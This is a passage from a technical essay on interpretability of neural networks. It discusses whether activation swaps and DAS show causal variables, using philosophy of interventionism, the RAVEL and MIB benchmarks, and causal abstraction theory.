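The last of the three cases looks similar at first. In the toy network by Geiger and colleagues, two neurons contain the network's two inputs rotated by 20 degrees. Changing the first input variable from 0 to 1 raises one neuron by 0.94 and the other by 0.34, and both neurons affect the output. Someone could object that a swap along the direction (0.94, 0.34) is fat-handed, because it changes the input variable as well as two neurons that are themselves causes of the output.

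This objection seems confused. In this network, the variable consists of the two neurons' values, so it can't change without a change in at least one of them. Still, it isn't obvious how Woodward's definition avoids the objection, and philosophers have argued about this since 2009, mostly in discussions of the mind and the brain.

### Baumgartner's argument

Many philosophers hold that mental properties depend entirely on physical ones without being identical to them. They usually express the dependence as supervenience. A property M supervenes on a lower-level state P if M cannot change unless P changes. A decision, for example, supervenes on brain processes if no one could have decided differently with exactly the same brain processes. Several of these philosophers, including Shapiro and Sober (2007), hoped that Woodward's theory would show how a decision can cause a bodily movement. Baumgartner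 argues that it implies the opposite:

1. If M causes Y, then an intervention on M with respect to Y is possible.
2. By condition 4, this intervention is independent of every cause of Y that bypasses M.
3. P causes Y.
4. P is not identical to M, and neither of them causes the other. So P's route to Y bypasses M.
5. The intervention must therefore change M independently of P.
6. But M cannot change unless P changes.
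7. So no such intervention is possible, and M does not cause Y.

The argument applies to any higher-level property. If M is the gender variable, P the pattern of activations and Y the pronoun, the argument implies that gender never causes the pronoun, however carefully researchers design the swap. Condition 3 fails too, because every action that changes M also changes P, and P can affect Y without going through M. Every intervention on a higher-level property is therefore fat-handed.

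Baumgartner does not believe the conclusion. He thinks that science should settle whether higher-level properties have such effects, and he takes the argument to show that one of its premises must be rejected. Leaving P off the list of variables under study would not let us keep all the premises, just as leaving drowsiness out of the trial's records would not stop the pill from being a sedative. Woodward's definition of an intervention doesn't refer to any such list, and for good reason. Baumgartner shows in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible* that a definition that checked only the listed variables could not distinguish a cause from something that merely shares a cause with the effect.

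### Woodward's reply

In *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, Woodward (2011) answers that arguments like this one rest on mistaken assumptions about what researchers should hold fixed. On his revised definition, an intervention on M may also change whatever M supervenes on, and researchers testing M's effects need not hold that base constant. This exemption does not cover variables with ordinary causal or statistical connections to M and Y, so the sedative pill still fails to qualify as an intervention.

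He supports this with a comparison to total cholesterol, which is by definition the sum of high-density and low-density cholesterol. Doctors may ask how total cholesterol affects heart disease, but they can't test this by changing the total while holding both kinds constant. That impossibility doesn't show that total cholesterol has no effect. Similarly, researchers testing whether a drug cures a disease don't try to vary whether patients take the drug while holding constant the chemicals that enter their bodies.

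The reply answers the objection to the toy network. Testing the first input variable's effect doesn't require changing it while holding both neurons fixed, which is impossible. Romero (2015), in *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms*, also uses fat-handed interventions to explain how levels are related without claiming that changes at one level cause changes at the other. On this picture, a swap changes the neurons and the variable at once, because the change in the variable consists in the change in the neurons rather than being caused by it.

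### Does the higher-level property do any work?

Baumgartner accepts that the revised definition is consistent, but doubts that Woodward's examples justify it. Total cholesterol is just the sum of the two kinds, and the medical researcher assumes that the drug works through its chemistry. In such cases there is only one causal process, described at two levels, so the lower level can't confound a test of the higher one. But people who believe that mental properties are irreducible think that the mental and physical properties are distinct, and it is unclear why one could not confound a test of the other.

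Baumgartner adds that no experiment could settle the matter. Suppose that in one world a decision and its brain process both cause the movement, while in another only the brain process does. Telling these worlds apart would require changing the decision while holding the brain process fixed, which supervenience rules out. Woodward answers that the two worlds have the same causal structure, in line with his slogan "no causal difference without a difference in manipulability relations". In Baumgartner's view, this turns the claim that decisions cause movements into a convention about how to draw diagrams.

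Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024), in *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, develop what they consider the strongest version of the argument against mental causation. If M causes Y, then replacing M by P in the relevant set of variables shows that P causes Y too. The same replacement shows that whatever intervenes on M also causes P, so the intervention always has two routes to Y. The argument never puts M and P in the same set, and it doesn't assume that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause. They avoid its conclusion by weakening supervenience, so that one physical state can occur with more than one mental state. In their numerical example, a physical state occurs with one mental state 75% of the time and with another 25% of the time. An intervention could then change the mental state while the physical state stays the same.

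Little of this needs to worry someone who studies neural networks. Interpretability researchers don't usually claim that a gender variable has powers beyond those of the activations. They define it through an alignment map, a function that translates the network's states into values of the variables in a hypothesised algorithm. Because a function gives exactly one value for each state, probabilistic supervenience doesn't apply here, but it isn't needed either. A variable defined this way is much more like total cholesterol than like an irreducible mind, so Woodward's exemption applies to it even by Baumgartner's standards.

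This answer is easy, but the exemption then covers whatever variable the researcher has defined, so it doesn't show that the variable deserves the name "gender".

### What counts as a separate cause

Weslake offers a principled way to decide which variables to control. Woodward's theory is based on ideal experiments, so two variables belong in the same causal model only if one could, in principle, set them to every combination of their values. Weslake applies the same standard to confounders, so a variable can confound a test of X only if it can appear in a model with X.

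Drowsiness meets this standard because people can be calm and alert or anxious and drowsy, so it confounds the trial even if nobody recorded it. A complete supervenience base doesn't meet the standard, since fixing the base also fixes whatever supervenes on it. The standard therefore gives a reason for Woodward's exemption other than the wish to rescue mental causation. It also separates variables that a researcher left out of the model from variables that could never have been in it.

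The standard also gives the right results for swaps. A model can represent a queen, a male nurse or a female actor, so rank and occupation can vary independently of gender and are possible confounders. The second coordinate in the numerical example is also a possible confounder if the model can represent either gender while that coordinate stays at 2.

However, Weslake notes, as most of the debate does not, that the exemption is straightforward only if the lower-level state that causes the behaviour fixes the higher-level property by itself. On many theories of mind it doesn't, because what a thought is about depends partly on its relations to other things, such as the thinker's surroundings. The brain state and the thought can then appear in the same model, where changing the thought while holding the brain state fixed makes no difference to behaviour. Weslake argues that Woodward's theory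 still allows a model in which the thought is a cause, but that this exposes a weakness in the theory.

Something similar applies to networks if one accepts Harding's criteria for representation. One criterion is that the states bear information about the property, which depends on how earlier layers produce those states from text. If the early layers were altered so that the state that used to follow "queen" now followed plural nouns, the later layers would still turn it into "she". But the state would no longer carry the same information about gender, so it would have lost part of what made it a representation of gender. A swap can reproduce the state, but whether that state has the right relation to inputs depends on what happens in unedited runs.

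### The exemption needs evidence of its own

Baetu argues that Woodward's exemption threatens the logic of experiments. A controlled experiment supports a causal claim by eliminating rival explanations, and no argument about what is legitimate to hold fixed can make a confounded result conclusive. Excluding a variable from the list of confounders because something supervenes on it therefore requires independent evidence of the supervenience. He doubts that such evidence is available for mind and brain, because experiments that stimulate the brain and observe a psychological effect show a causal connection, not supervenience.

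Baetu also rejects the cholesterol comparison. If "total cholesterol" is just a name for the sum of two quantities, the equation is true by definition and contains no information about the body. We could just as well define it as half of one quantity plus some function of the other. But if the equation means that all the cholesterol in the blood takes one of two forms, it is a hypothesis that measurements could refute.

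This seems too strict as an objection to the exemption. Even an arbitrary sum cannot change while all its parts stay the same, so demanding a test that holds them fixed makes no sense. But Baetu's distinction is the one that matters for swaps. No experiment could refute "Let $G$ be the component of the state along $d$", because it is a definition. Its certainty doesn't support the hypothesis that $G$ is the model's representation of the subject's gender.

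Baumgartner, Casini and Krickel, in *Horizontal Surgicality and Mechanistic Constitution*, find the same gap in research on mechanisms, where the question is which parts of a system make up some behaviour of the whole. They call an intervention "permissibly fat-handed" if it changes several variables at once but Woodward's revised definition allows it. Using such interventions to test whether a part helps make up a behaviour presupposes the answer, because they are permissible only if the part already belongs to the behaviour's supervenience base. The test would be to change the part and see whether the behaviour changes at the same moment, then change the behaviour and see whether the part does.

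The proposed remedy is an intervention that is surgical at each level taken separately, changing exactly one variable at the level of the whole and exactly one at the level of the parts. Assuming that a change in the whole always involves a change in some part that makes it up, the one part that changed must help make up the whole. In an amplifier with two transistors, for example, the behaviour of the whole is the overall amplification. Each transistor's amplification helps make it up, but a heat sink's activity does not.

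Engineers can measure an amplifier's overall amplification directly, but no one can measure the gender variable in a language model that way. Researchers infer a change in the variable either from the pronoun, which is the effect they want to explain, or from an alignment map, whose correctness is in question. So this remedy first requires some other evidence about what the state represents.

Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016), in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, find that under an adapted version of Woodward's theory, experiments of this kind cannot produce evidence that parts make up a whole. They add a criterion based on fat-handedness itself, but they too claim only that it yields indirect evidence.

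### What the reply excuses in a swap

Woodward's reply answers the objection that a swap changed the activations that make up the concept variable. It doesn't justify a swap that also copies occupation, or one that affects the pronoun through a coordinate that ordinary inputs don't change. Occupation and gender are separate features that happen to be correlated, and the revised definition still requires researchers to control for such features.

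People may disagree about which complaint applies. Suppose the first coordinate in the numerical example encodes gender. A swap along (1, 0) turns the king state into (6, 2), and $z$ rises to +5. Someone who objects that this swap "also changed the first coordinate" is mistaken, because changing that coordinate is how one changes gender in this network.

With the slanted direction (0.6, 0.8), the critic objects to the change in the second coordinate. A defender could answer that gender is made up of both coordinates, so changing the second was part of changing gender and Woodward's exemption covers it. If the defender is right, the swap was surgical; otherwise, more than half of its effect came by a route unrelated to gender. The edited state is (2.8, 4.4) and $z$ is +2.84 in either case, so repeating the swap would not show who is right.

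If the second coordinate is 2 in every unedited run, whether the sentence is about a king, a queen, an actor, an actress or anyone else, then it stays constant while gender varies. This is good evidence that gender isn't even partly made up of that coordinate.

A criterion from neuroscience combines edited and unedited evidence in a similar way. Craver and colleagues proposed it in 2021 for deciding whether a component belongs to the mechanism behind some behaviour, and *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (Baumgartner and Casini, 2025) examines it in detail. It requires that suppressing the component while the normal input is present changes the output, that stimulating the component produces the output, and that the normal input activates the component when nobody interferes. The activity that experimenters induce or suppress must also be of the same kind as the activity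 they observe without interfering, and in an overlapping range.

A successful swap provides only the stimulation result. Ablation could provide the suppression result, and recordings from unedited runs could provide the remaining one. The slanted swap would fail the matching requirement because it pushes the second coordinate to 4.4, whereas ordinary sentences leave it at 2.

Baumgartner and Casini still hold that surgical interventions on a higher-level phenomenon are impossible. Craver and colleagues avoid the difficulty by treating the phenomenon as a relation between an input and an output, so that intervening on it just means setting its input. Baumgartner and Casini object that this reduces "making up" a phenomenon to ordinary causation. That objection matters little if the goal is to find what carries the influence of "king" to the pronoun.

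Their other objection does apply here. The criterion can show that a component belongs to a mechanism but never that it doesn't. Either kidney can regulate the concentration of the blood on its own, so removing one has no effect, even though both belong to the mechanism. Backup components in a network could hide a gender variable in the same way. A direction can also fail to match and still have something to do with gender. The slanted direction fails because of the second coordinate, but 3.24 of its 6.84 units come through the coordinate that carries gender in ordinary sentences.

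## Which variable does a swap change?

A swap can be surgical as an intervention on one variable and fat-handed as an intervention on another, so we can learn little from its result until we specify the variable. Sometimes even that isn't enough, because two researchers can raise the same variable by the same amount, both without error, and get opposite results.

### One rise, two results

Woodward's example of total cholesterol also shows how this can happen. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, give a hypothetical case in which low-density cholesterol (LDL) promotes heart disease and high-density cholesterol (HDL) prevents it:

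| HDL | LDL | Total | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

Two diets can each raise people's total cholesterol from low to medium but have opposite effects on their risk. The diet that raises HDL lowers risk from 40% to 10%, while the one that raises LDL increases it to 80%. Woodward's exemption covers both diets, so both are proper interventions on total cholesterol, even though they give different answers about its effect.

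Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous, because setting the variable's value does not determine the values of the underlying variables. If someone asks what raising the total to medium does, one can give the whole range, 10% or 80%, or say "can't tell". A randomised trial would produce a single number, which would be misleading. A trial of the HDL diet would show a large benefit, and nothing in its data would indicate that another diet does harm.

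Observing people without intervening gives another answer. In the example, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other. Most people with a medium total have it because of high LDL, so the average risk at that total is about 61%. Someone who knew only the totals would see the risk rise from 40% to 61% and might well think the HDL trial was wrong.

The ambiguity goes away if heart disease depends only on the total. In a second version of the example, a medium total brings a 30% risk of heart disease whichever kind is high, so how one reaches that total makes no difference. But the example also includes another disease that depends only on HDL, with a probability of 20% when HDL is low and 90% when it is high. How one raises the total still matters a great deal for that disease.

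Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, concludes that an intervention is well defined only relative to an effect of interest. Dong also points out that holding HDL fixed, the usual remedy for confounding, doesn't help when the intervention is on total cholesterol. Raising the total then just means raising LDL, so researchers have to replace the total with its two parts. Coarse variables are easier to measure and cover more cases, though, so Dong would tolerate some ambiguity to keep them.

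A swap's formula determines every number in the edited state, but describing the result as "gender set to female" can be ambiguous. In the earlier two-dimensional example, suppose we define gender as the state's component along (0.6, 0.8), which is 0.6 times the first coordinate plus 0.8 times the second. The queen state (6, 2) and the edited state (2.8, 4.4) then have the same gender value, 5.2, but the logit difference is +5 for the queen state and +2.84 for the edited state.

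Researchers can look for this problem by copying from many sources that should share a value, such as queens, aunts, actresses and a surgeon who is a mother of three. If the pronoun flips for some sources but not others, "female" may cover states with different effects. Averaging over all the sources would hide this. However, Dong warns that inconsistent results can also come from flawed interventions on a good variable. For example, some swaps might have copied occupation along with gender.

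People may also disagree about what a variable consists of, as in Dong's example of race. If one account of race includes a component that affects the outcome and another leaves it out, "an intervention on race" describes two different experiments. The dispute over whether gender includes the second coordinate has the same form. Unedited runs can help settle that dispute, but Dong doubts that more evidence would end the one about race.

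### What makes a variable a good one

Woodward has proposed seven criteria for choosing variables, which Rice (2024), in *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice*, sets out and then criticises. Slightly shortened, they tell researchers to prefer variables that:

1. are clear targets for intervention, so that there is a definite answer about what would happen if someone changed them;
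2. have unambiguous effects on the other variables of interest;
3. can in principle change independently of the other variables' values;
4. satisfy the causal Markov condition, meaning that once we know a variable's direct causes, only its own effects can tell us more about it;
5. allow causal relationships that are as close to deterministic as possible;
6. have effects that stay the same when background conditions change;
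7. give a causal graph that matches the real dependencies.

Total cholesterol fails the second criterion in the first version of the example and passes it in the other. A direction in a language model could fail the sixth criterion if, for example, swapping along it changed the pronoun after "said that" but had no effect after "because". "The subject's gender" would then be too broad a name for what the direction carries.

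Rice objects that these criteria help only people who want causal explanations, and scientists build models for many other reasons. This matters little here, since "the model uses this concept" is a causal explanation. But Rice also argues that researchers can only choose among variables for which they have data, measurements and workable mathematics. So the variables in a successful scientific model are the best of those available, and better ones may exist.

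Researchers use swaps to test concepts that people have words for and for which they can write matched pairs of prompts. They usually test directions that a linear method can find at a chosen site. A high score for "gender" therefore shows that this label did well among the labels they tried.

### How finely to describe the cause

Suppose someone has trained a pigeon to peck at anything red, and it now pecks at a scarlet target. It seems better to say that the pigeon pecked because the target was red than because it was scarlet, since it would have pecked at a crimson target too.

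Woodward explains this preference with a requirement called proportionality. A description of the cause should give accurate information about when the effect would have been different, and nothing more. Ideally, every change in the cause goes with a change in the effect. "Scarlet or not" fails this requirement because the pigeon also pecks at crimson. A variable with a separate value for every shade is too detailed, since most changes of shade don't affect whether the pigeon pecks.

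Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, objects that this requirement doesn't favour red. A variable with only two values, scarlet and cyan, meets it fully, because the pigeon pecks at one and not at the other.

Franklin-Hall argues that requiring a variable's values to cover all the possibilities goes too far the other way. The pigeon might also peck if someone fed it, tickled its chin or stimulated its cerebellum. The best cause would then be "a red target, or food, or tickling, or electrical stimulation", and no scientist would give that explanation.

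McDonald, in *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims*, replies that a variable only has to cover the relevant possibilities. If the targets are paint chips from a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan ones, "scarlet or cyan" covers every possibility and is a good variable. If the chips can be any colour, it leaves out most of the possibilities, and "red or not" is the better variable. McDonald also holds that things which can occur together belong in separate variables. This seems to deal with the monstrous disjunction, because someone can feed a pigeon while it looks at a red target.

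Woodward later adopted a weaker version of proportionality. According to *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, it no longer counts superfluous detail against a variable, so it permits coarse variables without requiring them. For a neural network, the complete list of activations would then be as acceptable as any concept, and proportionality alone would give no reason to speak of gender instead of numbers.

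McDonald's reply is more useful here because a set of test prompts is much like the paint factory. If every prompt is about a king or a queen, the labels "king or queen" and "male or female" cover the possibilities and match the pronoun equally well. No result on those prompts could favour one label over the other. The claim about gender covers a larger set of sentences, so testing it requires prompts from that larger set.

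### Number, or this plural form?

Grammatical number shows how to choose such prompts. After "The dog near the gate", a model should prefer "is", and after "The dogs near the gate", it should prefer "are". The two prompts differ in both number and the noun itself. If swapping one direction at the noun turns "is" into "are", that direction might carry number, the presence of the particular form "dogs", or only a preference for the word "are".

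On the original pair, all three descriptions predict the same result. Other pairs separate them:

| Base prompt | Source prompt | Direction carries number | Direction carries the form "dogs" | Direction carries a preference for "are" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dog near the gate | The dogs near the gate | are | are | are |
| The dog near the gate | The geese near the gate | are | is | are |
| Yesterday, the dog near the gate | The dogs near the gate | were | were | not "were" |

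If the swaps produce "are" with the geese and "were" in the past tense, grammatical number is the only candidate variable that fits the results. More pairs like the one in the first row could not have shown this, however high their IIA.

There will always be other rival explanations. For example, the direction might carry "any noun form that is recognisably plural", which also fits the geese example. "This sheep" and "these sheep" can test this, because the noun looks the same in both. If a swap at "sheep" still changes the verb, the direction carries something that the model got from the earlier word. Ruling out rivals takes new prompts like these, because repeating the successful swap can't do it. Eventually the remaining rivals may be too contrived for anyone to defend.

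Mueller and colleagues build this kind of separation into their benchmark, MIB. They stress that the source prompt largely defines the task. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the right next word is "Mary". If the source prompt replaces one of these names with a random one, the experiment is about preferring the right name to a random one, which is not quite the same as producing the right name.

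MIB's multiple-choice questions are a clearer case. They normally label the options A to D, so the fourth option is D. Some source prompts use other labels or another order. Suppose a source question labels its options W to Z, and the fourth is correct. After a swap into an ordinary question, the model should output D if the swap carried over the answer's position, and Z if it carried over the letter.

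All these tests check whether a swap changes the right variable, but the swap should also leave other variables unchanged. If we take grammatical number from "The cats near the gate" and put it into "The dog near the gate began to", the model should still continue with "bark". If it continues with "meow", the swap has also changed the animal. The original dog-and-dogs pair could not have revealed this, because the animal is the same in both sentences.

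### Changing one attribute and no other

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) turned these two demands into a benchmark. For example, if a direction is supposed to encode a city's continent, copying the activation along it from "Tokyo is a large city" into "Paris is in the continent of" should change the answer from "Europe" to "Asia". The same swap in "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French".

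The benchmark has five kinds of entity: cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. For each of its 3,552 cities, it covers country, language, latitude, longitude, time zone and continent, using 150 prompt templates. The Cause score is the share of swaps after which the target attribute takes the source's value. The Iso score is the share after which another attribute keeps the base's value, averaged over all the other attributes. The overall score is their mean:

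$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso})$$

Huang and colleagues tested several methods on Llama2-7B, a 2023 model. They swapped states at the last token of the entity's name, tried all 32 layers and reported results for the best one. One test used entities absent from the methods' training data, and the other used new prompt templates.

| What the method swaps | New entities (%) | New templates (%) |
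|---|---|---|
| The whole state | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components (directions of greatest variation) | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Directions found by a linear probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| A learned selection of neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| The same, trained on both demands | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS directions | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| DAS directions trained on both demands | 60.1 | 65.6 |

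An edit that did nothing would score about 50% in total on prompts that the model answers correctly, because its Iso score would be perfect and its Cause score near zero. This makes the scores above look less impressive. The whole-state swap does worse than 50% because it tends to change every attribute at once. Only DAS and the two methods trained on both demands clearly beat 50% in both tests.

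The loss of ordinary DAS doesn't penalize side effects. Swapping the direction it found for a city's continent also changed the time zone 62% of the time. Multi-task DAS, the method in the last row, adds a penalty for changing the other attributes and largely removes this side effect. It needed only about 4% of the dimensions at the site. In general, swapping more dimensions raised Cause and lowered Iso, so a high Cause score from a large subspace is weak evidence of a specific variable.

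But Iso covers only the listed attributes. A swap that passes the test for continent might still change the model's answers about the city's climate or mayor.

In 2025, MIB applied this kind of test to newer models, including Llama-3.1 8B and Gemma-2 2B. It uses a part of RAVEL that covers the country, continent and language of cities. Across MIB's tasks, Mueller and colleagues found that DAS was best at locating causal variables and that sparse autoencoder features did no better than individual neurons. The second result is a reason not to treat a feature's readable label as evidence that the feature isolates a concept.

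Later that year, a shared task invited other teams to beat these results. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report significant gains from low-dimensional and non-linear projections of the states. Only one team entered this part of the competition, with two methods. *HyperDAS* (2025), which also uses RAVEL, is an attempt to automate the search for the right site, because earlier methods had to try every layer and token. Tests of selectivity are now part of the field's shared benchmarks, but few groups have competed on them.

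### When an attribute won't come apart

Huang and colleagues could not separate some pairs of attributes in RAVEL with any method they tried. Swaps meant to change a city's country also changed its language, and vice versa. The same happened with latitude and longitude. The swap methods may be inadequate, or the model may not represent these attributes separately.

Some evidence suggests that the swaps are not the problem. All five supervised methods had trouble with the same pairs, despite their different training objectives. Separating language from continent worked, so the methods were not simply too weak. Huang and colleagues therefore treat inseparability as a possible finding about how the model organises its knowledge.

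But all the methods swapped either neurons or linear directions, and always at one token. If the model stores language in a non-linear form or spreads it over several tokens, they could all have missed it. The result can also depend on the layer. When multi-task DAS targeted country, the Iso score rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, so someone who looked only at layer 8 might have concluded that the model does not distinguish country from the other attributes.

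A model must draw some distinction between country and language if it correctly answers that people in Lisbon and Rio both speak Portuguese and that the two cities are in different countries. More plausibly, the state at the city's name contains the country, and later layers work out the language from it. In that case, changing the country should change the language, just as reducing anxiety should change whatever anxiety affects. RAVEL would count this as a failure of isolation, even though the swap did what a surgical intervention on country should do.

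This would also explain why the problem occurs in both directions. If the state contains no separate variable for language, a method trained to change the language will find the direction for country, because that is the only direction there that changes the language. To test this, we can swap the supposed language direction from Lisbon into a prompt that asks which country Rio is in. The language is Portuguese in both runs, so swapping a true language direction should leave the answer as "Brazil". If the answer becomes "Portugal", the direction represents country and is mislabeled.

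Country and continent raise a further difficulty because a city's country determines its continent. If we change a model's "country" for Paris from France to Japan, the model passes RAVEL's test only if it then places Paris in Japan and still in Europe. No city could have both attributes, so as facts about cities the two variables fail Woodward's third criterion. A model can still store them separately, in which case the test is fair. But a model that infers the continent from the country would do badly on the test, because it would reasonably change the continent to Asia as well.

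That explanation doesn't work for latitude and longitude, because neither determines the other. Huang and colleagues note that the two have the same possible answers, which are numbers. The model may retrieve a location as a whole and pick out one coordinate later, or the swaps may act partly on the number the model is about to write. Asking the model whether one city is north or south of another might distinguish these explanations, because the answer isn't a number.

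A non-linear method might eventually find separate variables for some of these pairs. That would be evidence against the view that the model represents each pair with a single variable. The strength of that evidence would depend on the method, because a flexible enough recoding of the states can produce a distinction that the network never uses.

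## How flexible may the map from states to concepts be?

DAS always recodes a state by rotating it, but a swap can use any recoding that can be undone. Researchers who suspect that a network stores a concept in some curved or tangled form have good reason to try other recodings. But if the recoding is flexible enough, swaps succeed for almost any hypothesis about almost any network, including networks that cannot do the task.

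### What it takes to implement an algorithm

The theory of causal abstraction treats the network and the algorithm as two causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the values of others. In a network the variables are neurons, and in an algorithm they are things like "the subject's gender". An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value, and everything downstream is then computed using that value.

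An algorithm $H$ is an abstraction of a network $L$ if two translations exist. One of them, $\tau$, turns the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables. The other, $\omega$, turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. For every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers, they must satisfy

$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

So we get the same result whether we intervene on the network, run it and then translate the outcome, or translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) builds on this to explain what it means for any system, including a brain, to implement a computation.

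*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a match of this kind doesn't always show where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, settles this by giving each variable its own group of neurons. The groups may not overlap, and a variable's value may depend only on its own group.

### A network that matches

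Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate constructive abstraction with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes four inputs, each 0 or 1, and does a simple version of the matching task from the DAS experiments, answering "yes" if both pairs contain equal values or neither does. The obvious algorithm first sets $B_1$ to 1 if $x_1 = x_2$ and $B_2$ to 1 if $x_3 = x_4$, then answers "yes" if $B_1 = B_2$. Each comparison is an XNOR gate, which outputs 1 if its inputs are equal and 0 otherwise.

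The network has two hidden layers of four neurons each, $h$ and $k$, and one output neuron, $y$. Each neuron adds up its inputs with fixed weights and replaces a negative result with zero:

$$\begin{aligned} h_1 &= \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2) & h_2 &= \max(0,\, x_2 - x_1) \\ h_3 &= \max(0,\, x_3 - x_4) & h_4 &= \max(0,\, x_4 - x_3) \\ k_1 &= \max(0,\, h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4) & k_2 &= \max(0,\, h_3 + h_4 - h_1 - h_2) \\ k_3 &= \max(0,\, h_1 + h_2) & k_4 &= \max(0,\, h_3 + h_4) \end{aligned}$$

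$$y = \max(0,\; k_1 + k_2 - 0.99k_3 - 0.99k_4)$$

The sum $a = h_1 + h_2$ is 1 if the first pair is unequal and 0 if it is equal, and $b = h_3 + h_4$ does this for the second pair. In terms of these sums, the output is

$$y = \max(0,\; |a-b| - 0.99(a+b))$$

If exactly one pair is unequal, $y$ is 0.01. If both are equal or both unequal, $y$ is 0, which counts as "yes". (The last two weights have to be negative. With +0.99, two unequal pairs would give 1.98 and the wrong answer.)

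To match the algorithm to the network, let $B_1$ be 1 when $h_1 = h_2$, and let $B_2$ be 1 when $h_3 = h_4$. We can test this with a swap, using (1, 1, 0, 1) as the base and (1, 0, 0, 0) as the source. Each has one unequal pair, so the network answers "no" to both. Copying $h_1$ and $h_2$ from the source into the base makes $a = 1$ while $b$ stays at 1, so $y$ falls to 0 and the answer becomes "yes". The algorithm predicts this, because both pairs are now unequal. Its prediction is right for every base and source.

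The swap has to copy both neurons. Suppose the base begins (1, 0) and the source begins (0, 1), so the first pair is unequal in both inputs. Copying only $h_1$ from the source leaves $h_1 = h_2 = 0$, and the network treats the pair as equal.

### The same algorithm in a recoded circuit

Geiger, Harding and Icard also describe a circuit that gets the same answers in another way. It has two inner variables: $D_1$, which is 1 if $x_1 = x_2$, and $D_2$, the final answer, which the circuit computes directly from all four inputs. The output is a copy of $D_2$. Nothing depends on $D_1$, so changing it has no effect.

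This circuit doesn't seem to follow the two-step algorithm, because it never compares the results for the two pairs. But we can describe its state with new variables. Let $B_1 = D_1$, and let $B_2$ be 1 if $D_1 = D_2$:

| $D_1$ | $D_2$ (the output) | $B_1$ | $B_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each row has a different pair of values on both sides, so we can undo the recoding. In the new variables, the circuit matches the two-step algorithm perfectly. For the base (1, 1, 0, 1), $D_1$ is 1 and $D_2$ is 0, which gives $B_1 = 1$ and $B_2 = 0$. A source with an unequal first pair supplies $B_1 = 0$. Translating $B_1 = 0$ and $B_2 = 0$ back gives $D_1 = 0$ and $D_2 = 1$, so the output changes from "no" to "yes", as the algorithm predicts.

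The swap worked because the recoding computed the new answer and wrote it into $D_2$. The comparison of $B_1$ with $B_2$ happened in the table rather than in the circuit, where it would happen if the circuit implemented the algorithm.

Whether a system implements an algorithm therefore depends on which recodings we allow. In a neural network, the recoding is an alignment map $\phi$, an invertible function applied to the states of each layer. The general form of a swap is

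$$h_b \;\longrightarrow\; \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h_s)_{I},\; \phi(h_b)_{\text{rest}}\big)$$

where $I$ is the set of recoded coordinates that come from the source. If $\phi$ leaves the state as it is, this swaps neurons. If $\phi$ is a rotation, it is the subspace swap of DAS. If $\phi$ is itself a neural network, it can bend and fold the state space in complicated ways.

### With no limit on the map, every algorithm fits

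Philosophers have worried since the 1980s that, if we may map a program's states onto physical states however we like, almost any object runs almost any program. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a version of this for neural networks. Their theorem rests on five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could list them in a sequence. This holds for texts and digital images.
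2. Different inputs lead to different states in every layer.
3. For every layer and every possible answer, some state of that layer makes the network give that answer, with no ties.
4. The network is large enough for the algorithm. Each of the algorithm's variables can have a neuron of its own, in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, for any algorithm that solves the task, there is an alignment map under which every swap has the effect the algorithm predicts. The theorem covers only swaps that copy values the network reaches on some input or after another such swap, but these are the swaps researchers perform.

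The proof uses the fact that a layer has far more possible states than there are inputs. For the king and queen prompts, we can recode the states so that each coordinate alone identifies the prompt. The king state might become (1, 1) and the queen state (2, 2). Copying the first coordinate from the queen run into the king run then gives (2, 1). No prompt produces this combination, so we are free to choose which state of the network it stands for. We choose one from which the later layers produce whatever the algorithm predicts for this swap, whether that is "she" or, for a rival algorithm, "he".

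Assumption 3 guarantees that some state produces the required answer. Because networks are continuous functions, all the states close to it give the same answer, so there are enough unused states to give each combination its own and keep the map invertible. The proof repeats this construction layer by layer, using the leftover neurons to pass along the information that later steps need. It requires only that the later layers can produce each answer from some state.

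The assumptions are fairly realistic. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the usual architecture of language models, satisfy assumption 2 with probability 1 when their weights are random, if one ignores rounding. They also ran 1,280,000 inputs through a small trained network, repeated this ten times, and never found two inputs with the same state. Assumption 3 can fail for models with large vocabularies, though this seems rare in practice.

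### Aligning networks that cannot do the task

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but a researcher would still have to find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore repeated the original DAS experiments with more flexible maps, using reversible residual networks, which are neural networks that can also run backwards.

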